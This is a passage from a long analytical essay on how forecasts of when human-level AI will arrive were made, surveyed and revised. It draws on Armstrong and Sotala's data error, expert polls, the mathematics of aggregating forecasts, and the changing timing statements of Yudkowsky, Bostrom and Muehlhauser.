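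AI Impacts tested whether people fit their predictions of AI's arrival to their own lifespans. If they did, older people should predict shorter waits. In its edited version of the data, the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero.

Kelly's chart gave 2005 for Yudkowsky and 2004 for Bostrom, and both years had passed by the time he published it. The entries are misleading because they make the circle's early predictions look nearer and more definite than they were. Yudkowsky's 2005 was a target and the early end of a range that he had since given up. Bostrom's 1998 paper named no single year for superintelligence. Kelly's researcher may have taken 2004 from the paper's earliest date for hardware to match Bostrom's low estimate of the brain's computing power.

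The law would not explain their change of mind in any case. Yudkowsky was born in 1979 and Bostrom in 1973, so both could expect to live past 2040. Wanting to survive until the Singularity gave them no reason to prefer 2008 to 2035, or to widen their forecasts a few years later.

### An error in the spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions of when AI would arrive were no different from anyone else's. In May 2016, Grace showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this finding came from a misread column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

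The published data do not divide people into experts and non-experts, but one column records how each person arrived at the prediction. It has eight possible entries, such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The entry is "expert authority" for 62 predictions and something else for the other 33, the same as the paper's counts of experts and non-experts.

AI Impacts explained that "expert authority" seems to cover experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on expert opinion. The remaining 33 entries include experts who did give reasons. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good, Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber all appear in both groups. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AI, was classed as a non-expert, and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. Only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, but about thirty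 more had other problems.

Armstrong then counted the predictions again by profession, using an edited version of the data. His AGI researchers are people who work directly on artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. The group sizes below are reconstructed numbers of predictions that reproduce all of his percentages.

| Group | Predictions | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
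|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 22 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 15 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 8 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 58 | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, so the claim that expertise makes no difference does not hold. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim in the 2014 paper, giving standard deviations of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. The samples are very small, though. If the reconstruction is right, the 50% in the bottom right of the table represents four people.

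Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. This is clear for AGI researchers and futurists, but other AI researchers made about six predictions in that range and five beyond 75 years, which is too small a difference to show a preference. The findings that predictors disagreed widely and that Maes's pattern failed still hold, because neither used the faulty column. The argument for more uncertainty therefore lost only one piece of its evidence.

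AI Impacts also cleaned the data, leaving 65 predictions after removing duplicates, poll results, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. AGI researchers may have given earlier dates than other AI researchers because they understand the problem better, or because only optimists choose to work on it.

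In the cleaned data, predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far away, with a median wait of about thirty years. The correlation between the year of a prediction and its wait is only 0.13, so the people in the data as a group did not grow much more cautious over the years when Yudkowsky changed his mind. His 2001 prediction that AI was seven years away was unusually short, and he was not following a general move toward caution when he gave it up.

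The six predictions from before 1980 are an exception. All six have shorter waits than the median, which would happen by chance only (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, of the time. But they may not represent what researchers believed at the time. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field, and fewer than a third expected human-level AI within twenty years. The largest group thought it would take more than fifty years.

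### What the polls asked

People who publish a prediction usually have something exciting to announce, but polls also reach people who would never have written one down. When AI Impacts compared polls with public statements by similar people, the dates in the polls were roughly a decade later.

Four sets of polls and interviews from 2009 to 2013 asked people for the dates by which they thought AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on general AI in Washington in March 2009. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, collected 35 forms at a conference that FHI held in January 2011, from about 41% of those present. Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts in 2011 and 2012, and 20 of them gave all three dates, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*.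 For the largest poll, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote to 549 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 (31%) replied.

| Poll | Answers | What the machine must do | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Pass the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| FHI conference, 2011 | 35 | Replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
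| Kruel's interviews, 2011–2012 | 20 | Roughly match people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Four groups combined, 2012–2013 | 170 | Do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| – Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 | Same | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| – AGI conferences | 72 | Same | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| – Greek AI association | 26 | Same | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
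| – Most-cited AI authors | 29 | Same | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

Each figure is the median answer to that part of the question. Respondents in every poll except AGI-09 were told to assume that no catastrophe or similar disruption would halt progress, so the dates from those polls don't account for delays of that kind.

The 50% dates agree surprisingly well, given how different the predicted events are. Kruel's wording allowed the machine to match people "perhaps unevenly", while Sandberg and Bostrom required common sense and social skills as well as scientific creativity. That may be why Sandberg and Bostrom's 90% date is so much later. In the AGI-09 poll, the Turing test was one of four milestones, and respondents disagreed about the order in which a machine would reach them. One argued that Nobel-quality science would be easier than passing the Turing test, because a machine taking the test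 has to hide how much better than people it is at some things. Most respondents thought an extra hundred billion dollars a year would make little difference, and several expected it to slow the work down, much as Yudkowsky had said in 2008.

Sandberg announced the FHI results on his blog in April 2011, in *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011). By then, FHI had published a range of 122 years, from 2028 to 2150. The respondents were guests at its conference, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take their opinions with "a large grain of salt". Only one question could be checked soon afterwards. It asked whether IBM's computer Watson would beat the champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! the month after the survey. The median answer was a 64.5% chance, and Watson won.

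AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) collects other polls, whose results depended heavily on the question asked. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 41% of 123 people thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never". In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein got 888 answers online, most of which placed AI within half a century. Hanson asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance to human ability. About half said 5% to 10%, and nearly all the rest said less than 10%. At 5% to 10% every twenty years, a subfield would need 200 to 400 years to cover the whole distance.

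Hanson's respondents were reporting on work they knew well, which is closer to the conditions under which experts judge well. But his sample is small and informal, and he had to assume a steady pace of progress. A large survey of machine-learning researchers in 2016 also found that wording affected the answers. The median dates were 2056 or later when the question described a machine that could do every task, and 2106 or later when it was framed in terms of particular occupations. This fifty-year difference from wording alone is a better reason for a wide forecast than anything in the table above, because it suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind.

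### Who answered, and what the medians hide

Some polls overrepresented optimists. AGI conferences attract people who think general AI is achievable soon enough to work on, and AI Impacts thought this had probably biased the AGI-09 results. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, people from the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered. This matters because the combined 50% date was 2040, the same as the AGI group's, while the other three groups gave 2048, 2050 and 2050.

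Non-response could bias the poll further. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, refused to take part and told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They picked 28 other non-respondents at random, pressed them by email and got three replies. Two expected AI earlier than their group's median and one expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that the majority who had not responded were more sceptical, but said that three replies were too few to settle the question.

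The guide to Bostrom's book estimates that selection shifts the median forecast by a few decades at most. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies selection towards early dates as the only plausible large bias in such forecasts, but still considers them fairly informative. Correcting for this bias would move the median later and perhaps extend the late end of the range.

The medians also conceal how far apart the answers were. Sandberg and Bostrom published the details for their 35 forms:

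| | Earliest | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% date | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% date | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% date | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

Two more people implied that AI was impossible, and another three put the chance that it would ever arrive between 50% and 90%.

Müller and Bostrom's averages leave out everyone who ticked "never". Only seven people did so for the 50% date, but 28, about one in six, did for the 90% date. If those 28 are counted as later than any year, the median moves up to about the 60th percentile of the years people named, so the true 90% median is later than 2075. Some answers also conflict. Nearly 18% ticked a box to say that no method would ever contribute to such a machine, yet only 4% said that the chance of one would never reach 50%.

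### Does disagreement justify a wide forecast?

Armstrong and Sotala reasoned that if people with the same training reach opposite conclusions, their conclusions can't come from the training, so outsiders should discount them. Experts' dates span a century, but whether any one person's forecast should be that wide depends on what the disagreement consists of.

Suppose that three invented experts each have a narrow forecast. They expect AI in 2030, 2050 and 2100, and each gives an 80% chance that the date is right to within five years. A pollster who reports the median of each column gets 2045, 2050 and 2055, and the experts look as if they agree. Someone with no reason to prefer one expert to another should instead average their probabilities for each year:

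*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + *F*₃(*t*)) ÷ 3

This gives a 10% date of about 2028 and a 90% date of about 2102. The range grows from ten years to seventy-four. In general,

variance of the average forecast = average variance of each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' means

How much disagreement between experts widens the average forecast therefore depends on how unsure each expert already is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which gathers monthly forecasts from 339 experts, attributes roughly half of the total variance to disagreement and half to the experts' own uncertainty. At that ratio, taking the other experts seriously increases the standard deviation of a typical expert's forecast by a factor of √2, or about 40%. This is a useful correction, but it would not turn a twenty-year range into a hundred-year one.

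Averaging can also make a forecast too wide. Say that two well-calibrated experts start from even odds on some question, study independent evidence and each reach 70%. Their average is 70%, but the two pieces of evidence together justify

0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84%

*Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) points out that averaging the forecasts of well-calibrated experts can produce an underconfident forecast. It also warns against inferring from a group's record whether its individual members are overconfident. Averaging AI forecasts probably carries little risk of making the range of likely dates too wide. The experts read the same papers and watched the same computers get faster, so their evidence was far from independent, and, as Armstrong and Sotala argued, they lacked the feedback that would have made them well calibrated.

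Grace suspected that people use "human-level AI" for different events, from a near-perfect copy of a human mind to software that is cheaper than a worker. If so, the spread of predicted dates overstates the uncertainty about any one of those events. Agreement between polls is also hard to interpret, because several groups can share a median of 2045 without any of them having good evidence for it. When Grace looked for the reasoning behind the predictions, she found little, and thought that most were closer to gut reactions than to careful models. Armstrong had the impression that predictors rarely cited each other and often just guessed.

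The disagreement counts most strongly against narrow forecasts. If many people each claim to know the decade, and they name different decades, most of them must be wrong, and a newcomer with no better evidence should be no more confident than they should have been. The disagreement counts less against someone who has new evidence, and it does little to settle whether the date by which AI is 90% likely to have arrived should be 2100 or 2500. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to gauge opinion, not to get well-founded predictions, and Bostrom discussed the results in *Superintelligence*.

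Later polls have not settled the date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported on a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the largest of its kind. According to AI Impacts, respondents gave AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, a 50% chance by 2047 and a 90% chance by 2186. In the 2022 survey, those years were 2029, 2060 and 2288. The 50% date moved thirteen years earlier in a single year, which supports the wide uncertainty that researchers expressed in 2022.

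In spring 2026 the median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median at FHI's conference fifteen years earlier was also 2050, but the two figures are only loosely comparable. Under the 2026 definition, a machine must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The 2026 median is also conditional on AGI arriving this century, so the date by which AGI is more likely than not to have arrived must be later than 2050.

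Forecasters now get some of the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing, because they also predict events in the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record on the benchmark of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, which reached 3.1 hours. Most of the progress that the median expert expected by December had therefore happened by early May. One result isn't enough to conclude that the panel is badly calibrated, but it counts against treating a median of 2050 as a reason to ignore the next few years.

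## What the Singularity Institute and Bostrom said about timing, 2010 to 2014

The Singularity Institute and Bostrom published their main statements on timing between 2010 and 2014. None of them names a year. The earliest gives no probabilities, and later ones limit how confident anyone should be. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew in which decade AI would arrive, although he had a median date of his own.

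### No date, then limits on confidence

Yudkowsky and colleagues opened the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper by writing that the institute "doesn't know exactly when the intelligence explosion will occur". This admits very little uncertainty, since someone who was sure it would occur between 2045 and 2055 could say the same. They expressed more uncertainty in a later section, writing that they didn't know how to build a human-level AI and so couldn't have much confidence that one would arrive in the next few decades, but that they couldn't rule out unforeseen advances. They added that researchers had often found the problem harder than expected, but also had advantages that the field's founders had lacked, such as enormous datasets and much more money from the technology industry.

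This is agnosticism without numbers, compatible with either a 5% or a 50% chance of AI by 2040. It still relies on an unstated judgement that the chance of AI within a few decades is large enough to prepare for. Yudkowsky and colleagues didn't say how large, because they thought the stakes were high enough that a safety strategy should allow for AI in the medium term anyway. They recommended starting with work whose benefits compound, such as theory that later researchers could build on, which is a sensible choice whether AI is twenty or sixty years away.

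Muehlhauser and Salamon put numbers on the uncertainty in their 2012 chapter, when they warned against 90% confidence either way about AI this century. If *F*(2100) is the probability that AI has arrived by the end of 2100, they were recommending

0.1 < *F*(2100) < 0.9

This sets limits on forecasts without making one. It allows probabilities as different as 15% and 85%, and it barely restricts forecasts about the near future, since someone could give AI an 85% chance of arriving by 2030 and still be within the limits.

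### Neither thirty years nor a hundred

Muehlhauser made the institute's fullest statement on timing in 2013, in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?*, which replied to a burst of articles. He began by noting that Kevin Drum had predicted in Mother Jones that AIs would be as smart as humans by 2040, and that writers at Forbes and The Economist roughly agreed. Drum based his date on extrapolating from hardware, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*.

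*Superintelligence Reading Group 2* summarises Muehlhauser's review of the usual methods for predicting when AI would arrive, all of which he found inadequate. He had the familiar doubts about polls, expert judgement and hardware trends. He added that software progress is also hard to extrapolate, because it often comes in jumps and is hard to measure. The pace of progress might also change, for example if Moore's law ended, researchers used up the easy discoveries, or society collapsed.

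Muehlhauser then wrote that we can't be confident that AI will come in the next 30 years, or that it will take more than 100 years, and that "anyone who is confident of either claim is pretending to know too much". He set the threshold for "confident" at 70%.

Thirty years from 2013 is 2043, and a hundred is 2113. The table tests three invented forecasts against his verdict and the one from 2012. Ada and Ben are the forecasters from the first section, with their probabilities spread evenly between the dates they gave, and Cleo is a sceptic.

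| | AI by 2043 | AI by 2100 | No AI by 2113 | 2012 verdict | 2013 verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 22% | over 90% | under 10% | Too confident | Allowed |
| Ben | 41% | 63% | 33% | Allowed | Allowed |
| Cleo | 5% | 20% | 78% | Allowed | Too confident |

Each verdict rules out some forecasts that the other allows. The later one is stricter with sceptics, because it requires at least a 30% chance of AI by 2113. But it allows Ada's forecast, which puts 80% of her probability on two decades in the middle of the century. Muehlhauser's reasons for the later verdict clearly count against a forecast like hers, since someone who can't predict software has no good basis for choosing two particular decades.

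Elsewhere in 2013 he called his position "normative agnosticism", meaning that he didn't know when AI would come and neither did anyone else. Like Armstrong and Sotala, he compared dating AI to dating mathematical proofs. Mathematicians solved the third of David Hilbert's 1900 problems that same year and the seventh in the 1930s, but by 2013 they still hadn't solved the eighth, which includes the Riemann hypothesis.

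One reader answered that people can still try. Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette had just studied how long 144 mathematical conjectures waited for a proof. They thought their data too poor for a firm conclusion, but couldn't reject the simplest model, in which each open conjecture has about a 1% chance of falling each year. Suppose AI needs one missing idea that is about as hard to find as a typical conjecture is to prove. Then

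P(within 30 years) = 1 − e^(−0.3) ≈ 26%

P(more than 100 years) = e^(−1) ≈ 37%

Both figures are well under 70%, so this crude probability model supports Muehlhauser's verdict. But the result changes if AI needs two such ideas and nobody can start on the second before finding the first. The chance of AI within thirty years then falls to 4%, and the chance that it takes more than a hundred years rises to 74%, above his 70% limit. By refusing to be confident in a late date, Muehlhauser therefore assumes that few ideas are missing, or that they will come faster than proofs of old conjectures have.

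Muehlhauser didn't regard the uncertainty as permanent. He recommended several of the same remedies as Armstrong and Sotala, and also combining many people's forecasts.

### "I don't know which decade"

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looked for questions about the intelligence explosion whose answers would change what people should do and which research had some hope of answering. He wrote that everyone at the institute would love to know how much time was left, but he doubted that research could answer that question. He already held the view he would spell out in the 2021 dialogues, that a steady hardware trend isn't enough to predict the date: "a predictable number times an unpredictable number is an unpredictable number". He expected to learn from a formal model only that he was very uncertain.

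Yudkowsky summarized his view as "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" The second half is a much bolder claim, because it covers everybody's evidence, including evidence he had never seen. He described how one might defend it, by showing that every plausible model makes the date depend strongly on quantities that nobody could know. In a footnote he accepted Katja Grace's exception, which was that the date might still correlate with something people can observe. Nobody can track the molecules in a kettle, for instance, but anyone who knows the kettle's power can say roughly when it will boil.

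He also said that this kind of ignorance "still has to correspond to some probability distribution over decades", though not a tight one, and that people in this position should prepare for several outcomes.

In the same paper he was confident that an intelligence explosion would follow once an AI could improve itself well enough. This was compatible with his uncertainty about timing because the two beliefs rested on different evidence. He argued for the explosion largely from the evolution of the human brain, which seemed to have met no barrier on the way to greater intelligence. That history is almost no evidence of when programmers will learn to write the software.

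### The weak conclusion in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom thought the polls he discussed in *Superintelligence* were too unreliable to support a strong conclusion. He drew a weak one, which AI Impacts quotes, that human-level AI has a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and "a non-trivial chance of being developed considerably sooner or much later". This describes a wide distribution in words rather than numbers, so one reader might take "fairly sizeable" to mean 20% and another 60%.

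Bostrom thought the experts' medians put too little probability on late dates. He considered a 10% chance of AI still not existing by 2075, or even by 2100, too low. He therefore gave AI less than a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, assuming that no disaster interrupted science. Muehlhauser and Salamon had set the same upper limit two years earlier.

The polls also asked how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* gives the answers as a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. The date of superintelligence is therefore even less certain than the date of human-level AI, because it adds decades of uncertainty about the time between the two.

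Bostrom was suspicious of the twenty-year horizon that Armstrong and Sotala had found to be common, and called it "the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change". In the reading group's discussion, one participant compared AI forecasters to bank strategists, who also want to make an impression without being proved wrong. The participant said that a five-year forecast counts as long-term in banking, and reported never having seen an explicit one beyond ten years. So this motive might explain why forecasters favour a particular horizon, but it doesn't explain why AI forecasters favour twenty years.

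Muehlhauser later offered a more innocent explanation in a review of past forecasts for Open Philanthropy. Perhaps people with no idea when a technology will arrive generally say 10 to 50 years, because ten feels like the soonest reasonable answer and anything over fifty feels overconfident. If he is right, "a few decades" is often just a polite way to express ignorance, and it is a misleading way. Someone who knew only that AI was between one year and a thousand years away, and who thought each tenfold stretch equally likely, would give the years from 10 to 50 a chance of

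log₁₀(50 ÷ 10) ÷ log₁₀(1000 ÷ 1) ≈ 23%

People in 2014 knew more than that about brains and computers, which was a reason to give those decades a probability above 23%. But a forecaster would need to know a great deal to justify giving them 90%.

### Probabilities that show in people's choices

The Uncertain Future project had argued that people's actions reveal probabilities they refuse to state. Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed, writing that uncertainty is not a "get out of prediction free" card. In a draft of their chapter, they pointed out that readers will either save for retirement or not, and either support work on AI risk or not, and that the results will depend partly on whether AI comes soon. Yudkowsky's essay "I Don't Know" had also argued against refusing to assign any probabilities.

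In 2011 a LessWrong reader cited that essay to accuse Yudkowsky of hypocrisy. The mathematician John Baez had asked him about timescales in an interview, and Yudkowsky had answered that he had no logical way of knowing and was reluctant to make something up. Another reader replied that refusing to give any distribution is quite different from refusing to give one that is too narrow. This reader also recalled hearing that Yudkowsky spent about half of his planning effort on scenarios in which the Singularity came before 2040 and half on later ones, but wasn't sure of the year.

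That looks like a median of 2040, but effort and probability are different things. Suppose that someone divides effort in proportion to how likely each scenario is and how much good an hour of work would do in it. Let *p* be the probability that the Singularity comes before 2040, and let an hour spent preparing for that be worth *k* times as much as an hour spent preparing for a later one. An even split then means

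*p* × *k* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

With *k* = 1, the probability is 50%. If early scenarios are twice as worthwhile to work on, perhaps because fewer other people will have worked on them, it is 33%. If they are half as worthwhile, perhaps because there is too little time to do much, it is 67%. An even split of effort therefore narrows the range of possible probabilities but doesn't give an exact one. Anyone who thought the chance was only 5% would need to value work on early scenarios nineteen times as highly as work on later ones to divide effort evenly.

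The first reader was still unimpressed and said that "50% before 2040" didn't sound very uncertain. But that figure is a median, which doesn't show how wide the distribution is. The reader also suggested that a wider distribution should make people feel safer, since it leaves less probability on the near future. That is true for someone who used to be sure of 2015, but someone who used to be sure of 2050 would now put more probability on the near future.

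The institute's statements about timing had substance because it gave its 2012 and 2013 limits as probabilities, and anyone could check a plan against them. Critics can still fairly say that it could have published more numbers.

### A median that Yudkowsky printed and took out

Yudkowsky was less sceptical than "I don't know which decade" suggests. An earlier version of the 2013 paper gave his median as "more like 2035" and that of Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, as "more like 2080". He added that both had very broad ranges and that he was trying to work out why they disagreed.

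A reader then asked Yudkowsky how he had calculated the date of 2035, "presumably give or take a decade". The paper gave no such margin and said roughly the opposite. Yudkowsky replied that he might take the years out and say only that the two medians were 45 years apart. He wrote that trying to time the intelligence explosion was "a huge distraction", though he also called the timing an important probability distribution. The September 2013 revision omits the years but keeps the 45-year gap. Nothing in the exchange suggests that his estimate had changed. He removed the years, which accurately reported his opinion, because a reader had taken them to be much more precise than they were.

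The date did matter to Yudkowsky, so the distraction must have been something else. He had discussed timing with Shulman that January in the comments on a LessWrong post about cryonics, ahartell's *Update on Kim Suozzi (cancer patient in want of cryonics)* (2013). Shulman put the median for loosely human-level AI near the end of the century, provided that no catastrophe stopped progress, and said the estimate wasn't very stable or solid. Yudkowsky found it "enormously optimistic". If he believed it, he wrote, he would breathe a huge sigh of relief and spend almost all of his current time and funding on launching the Center for Applied Rationality, a sister organization that taught people to reason better. He would also write much more about engineered diseases and global warming. He might keep working on safe AI, but mostly for the benefit of his successors.

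The date mattered a great deal to Yudkowsky's plans, but he doubted that modelling could improve his estimate. His conversation with Shulman is some evidence against that doubt. Once each knew the other's median, they began to argue over reasons, which they could hardly have done if each had said only "I don't know". Yudkowsky listed what he would have to conclude if AI arrived only in 2120 without any great catastrophe, including that Moore's law had almost completely stopped within ten or twenty years of 2013 and that Sandberg had been wrong about nearly everything to do with uploading. Shulman answered that chip parts were due to shrink to the size of atoms on about that schedule, which was a natural place for the trend to fail, and that Sandberg's simulation was centred around 2075. He added that software for games, speech and vision had been improving at a fairly steady rate, which pointed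 to decades more work on many tasks.

Other readers were surprised too. One had assumed that the institute's researchers had agreed on a distribution long before. Shulman's figure, the average of his last several predictions, was 2083. Yudkowsky said he hadn't heard it and that it lay outside the range he thought they shared. Shulman remembered discussing such timelines the year before.

Two people can both be very uncertain about when AI will arrive and still disagree about what to do. Neither man published the width of his distribution, so the spread in this table is invented. The table uses a log-normal curve starting in 2013 for each man, with a 10% chance that the wait is less than a fifth of his median wait and a 10% chance that it is more than five times his median wait.

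| | Median | 10% to 90% range | Chance of AI within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2035 | 2017 to 2123 | 47% |
| Shulman | 2080 | 2026 to 2348 | 17% |

The ranges overlap for almost a century, and both men could truthfully say they didn't know in which decade AI would arrive. Yet one puts the chance of AI within twenty years at nearly one in two, and the other at about one in six. A donor or a student choosing a career would have wanted to know which estimate a speaker held.

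The objection that private medians were earlier than the public tone suggested is therefore right about Yudkowsky but wrong about Shulman, whose median was later than most readers would have guessed. The staff's medians were nearly half a century apart, so "doesn't know exactly when" described the institute accurately.

There are better reasons to withhold a number than the fear of being misread. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, a later essay, warns that stated probabilities feed information cascades, in which people repeat one another's figure until a single guess looks like a consensus. A probability also mixes what a person has a model of with what they don't, which hides the useful part. These are good arguments for publishing the reasoning along with the number, but weaker ones for publishing neither, because readers will then guess the number from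 the speaker's tone. Yudkowsky conceded as much in 2021, when he called naming particular years "cognitively harmful" but acknowledged that his outward behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050.

### How to tell whether a wide claim is wrong

The institute also had a motive to be vague. In a public question session, Muehlhauser described it as basically a maths research institute plus an advocacy group. An advocacy group that had once hoped to finish in 2008 had reason to prefer statements that the passing of time could not prove wrong. Yudkowsky recognised this general temptation. In the 2013 paper he wrote that anyone the institute funded to model the intelligence explosion would have to be free of strong biases, including a bias towards uncertain results.

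A wide distribution doesn't escape testing, however. A standard method scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the year in which the event happened:

score = ln *f*(*t*)

Forecasters expect to score best under this rule when they report what they really believe. Someone who widens a forecast just to be safe moves probability away from the most likely years and, on average, scores worse. Ada and Ben's forecasts illustrate this, assuming the last tenth of Ada's probability is spread evenly up to 2200.

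| AI arrives in | Ada's probability for that year | Ben's probability for that year | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.33% | 1.33% | Ben, by a factor of 4 |
| 2045 | 4% | 1.33% | Ada, by a factor of 3 |
| 2150 | 0.07% | 0.27% | Ben, by a factor of about 4 |

If AI arrives when Ada expects it, her narrow range will have been a better forecast than Ben's wide one, but finding out could take decades. Ada gave a 90% chance that AI would not arrive by the end of 2040, and Ben gave 63%. If it has not arrived by then, thirty years of waiting will have shifted the odds between them in Ada's favour by a factor of only 1.4.

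A bare refusal to predict provides no *f*(*t*), so it cannot be scored. The 2010 statement is such a refusal, equally compatible with AI arriving in 2015 or in 2300. Bostrom's "fairly sizeable chance" is not much easier to score. Muehlhauser's limits are harder to classify because they concern what the evidence justifies. If AI had arrived in 2020, someone who had been 95% sure of it would have been right by luck and still overconfident by Muehlhauser's standard.

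His claim can be tested. If nobody has the evidence to be confident, then confident forecasters should, as a group, be right much less often than they expect, and their forecasts should change a lot as new evidence comes in. The average Metaculus forecast of the time left until general AI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period, according to Forethought's recent essay *Broad Timelines*, which argues that lasting disagreement between experts calls for a broad distribution. This 45-year drop equals the gap between Yudkowsky and Shulman. Anyone who had been sure of the 50-year figure badly underestimated how much there was still to learn. The drop doesn't show that the 5-year figure is more reliable. In 2025, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares still wrote in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, that they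 didn't know how long it would take.

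## Which explanations of the change fit the record

Six things could have moved these forecasters from near dates to wide ranges. Their target years passed without AI, Yudkowsky gave up his plan to build it quickly, and the hardware argument became less convincing. They also learned how overconfident people are, wanted academics and donors to take them seriously, and let new people speak for the Singularity Institute. These causes would have affected different people at different times, so it helps to start with the order of events.

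| Date | Who | What they said or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Bostrom | Outlines a case for superintelligence by 2033 |
| January 2001 | Yudkowsky | Expects the Singularity in about 2008, perhaps as late as 2020 |
| Late 2002 | Yudkowsky | Decides he doesn't know how to build a safe AI |
| August 2006 | Yudkowsky | Calls his old 90% range "complete gibberish" |
| March 2008 | Bostrom | Puts superintelligence by 2033 below 50% |
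| 2010 | Singularity Institute | Doesn't know exactly when |
| 2012 | Muehlhauser and Salamon | Warn against 90% confidence either way about this century |
| 2013 | Muehlhauser | Rejects confidence in under 30 years or over 100 |
| 2014 | Bostrom | Sees a "fairly sizeable chance" by mid-century |

### Missed dates came too late

The timing of the change suggests that missed dates did not cause it. Yudkowsky dropped his old plan in late 2002, before any of the predicted years (2005, 2008 and 2010) had arrived. When he dismissed his range of 2005 to 2025 in August 2006, only 2005 had passed.

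Such a short wait should hardly have troubled anyone who believed that range. Suppose Yudkowsky spread his 90% so that the probability for each year rose steadily from 2005 to a peak in 2018 and then fell to zero in 2025, and he split the other 10% evenly between earlier and later years. His chance of AI by August 2006 would have been about 6%, nearly all of it from the years before 2005. Under this forecast, AI would probably not have arrived by then, so he must have rejected the forecast for some reason other than AI's absence.

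This explanation fits Bostrom no better. The only dates he had predicted that had passed by March 2008 were for computer hardware, and that hardware had arrived on time. Vinge did not change either end of his range of dates after the early end passed.

Missed dates may have kept the ranges wide after other causes had widened them. An institute that had aimed for 2008 would have been embarrassed to announce a new target in 2010. But this is a guess about motives, and the change had begun eight years earlier.

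### The lost schedule and the missing graph

The end of Yudkowsky's plan fits the timing much better. His last known target years date from 2001, and he later disowned everything he had written up to then. But he still wanted to build AI. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a critical post by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, cites a recruiting page for programmers that Garfinkel dates to about 2005. On that page, Yudkowsky describes "the AI theory we're planning to use" and says it might let the project get by with very few people, as long as they were brilliant.

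He kept the ambition but dropped the schedule, probably because the work now included making an AI safe, and he had no idea how long that would take.

This explanation can't account for Bostrom, who never planned to build an AI, or for Muehlhauser, who began to follow AI forecasting closely only in 2011. Doubts about the hardware argument could explain the change in all three men. If those doubts caused it, people who stopped trusting the trend in computing power should have widened their date ranges for AI without becoming less sure of other things.

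In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the journalist John Horgan, Yudkowsky himself linked wide uncertainty about AI's arrival to the lack of a way to measure progress. He said that nobody can use Moore's law to predict when AI will arrive, because AI is a software problem. The only threshold he cared about was AI becoming capable of strong self-improvement. He said there was no graph of progress towards that threshold, so nobody could know whether it was near or far. "Ignorance implies a wide credibility interval," he added, "not being certain that something is far away."

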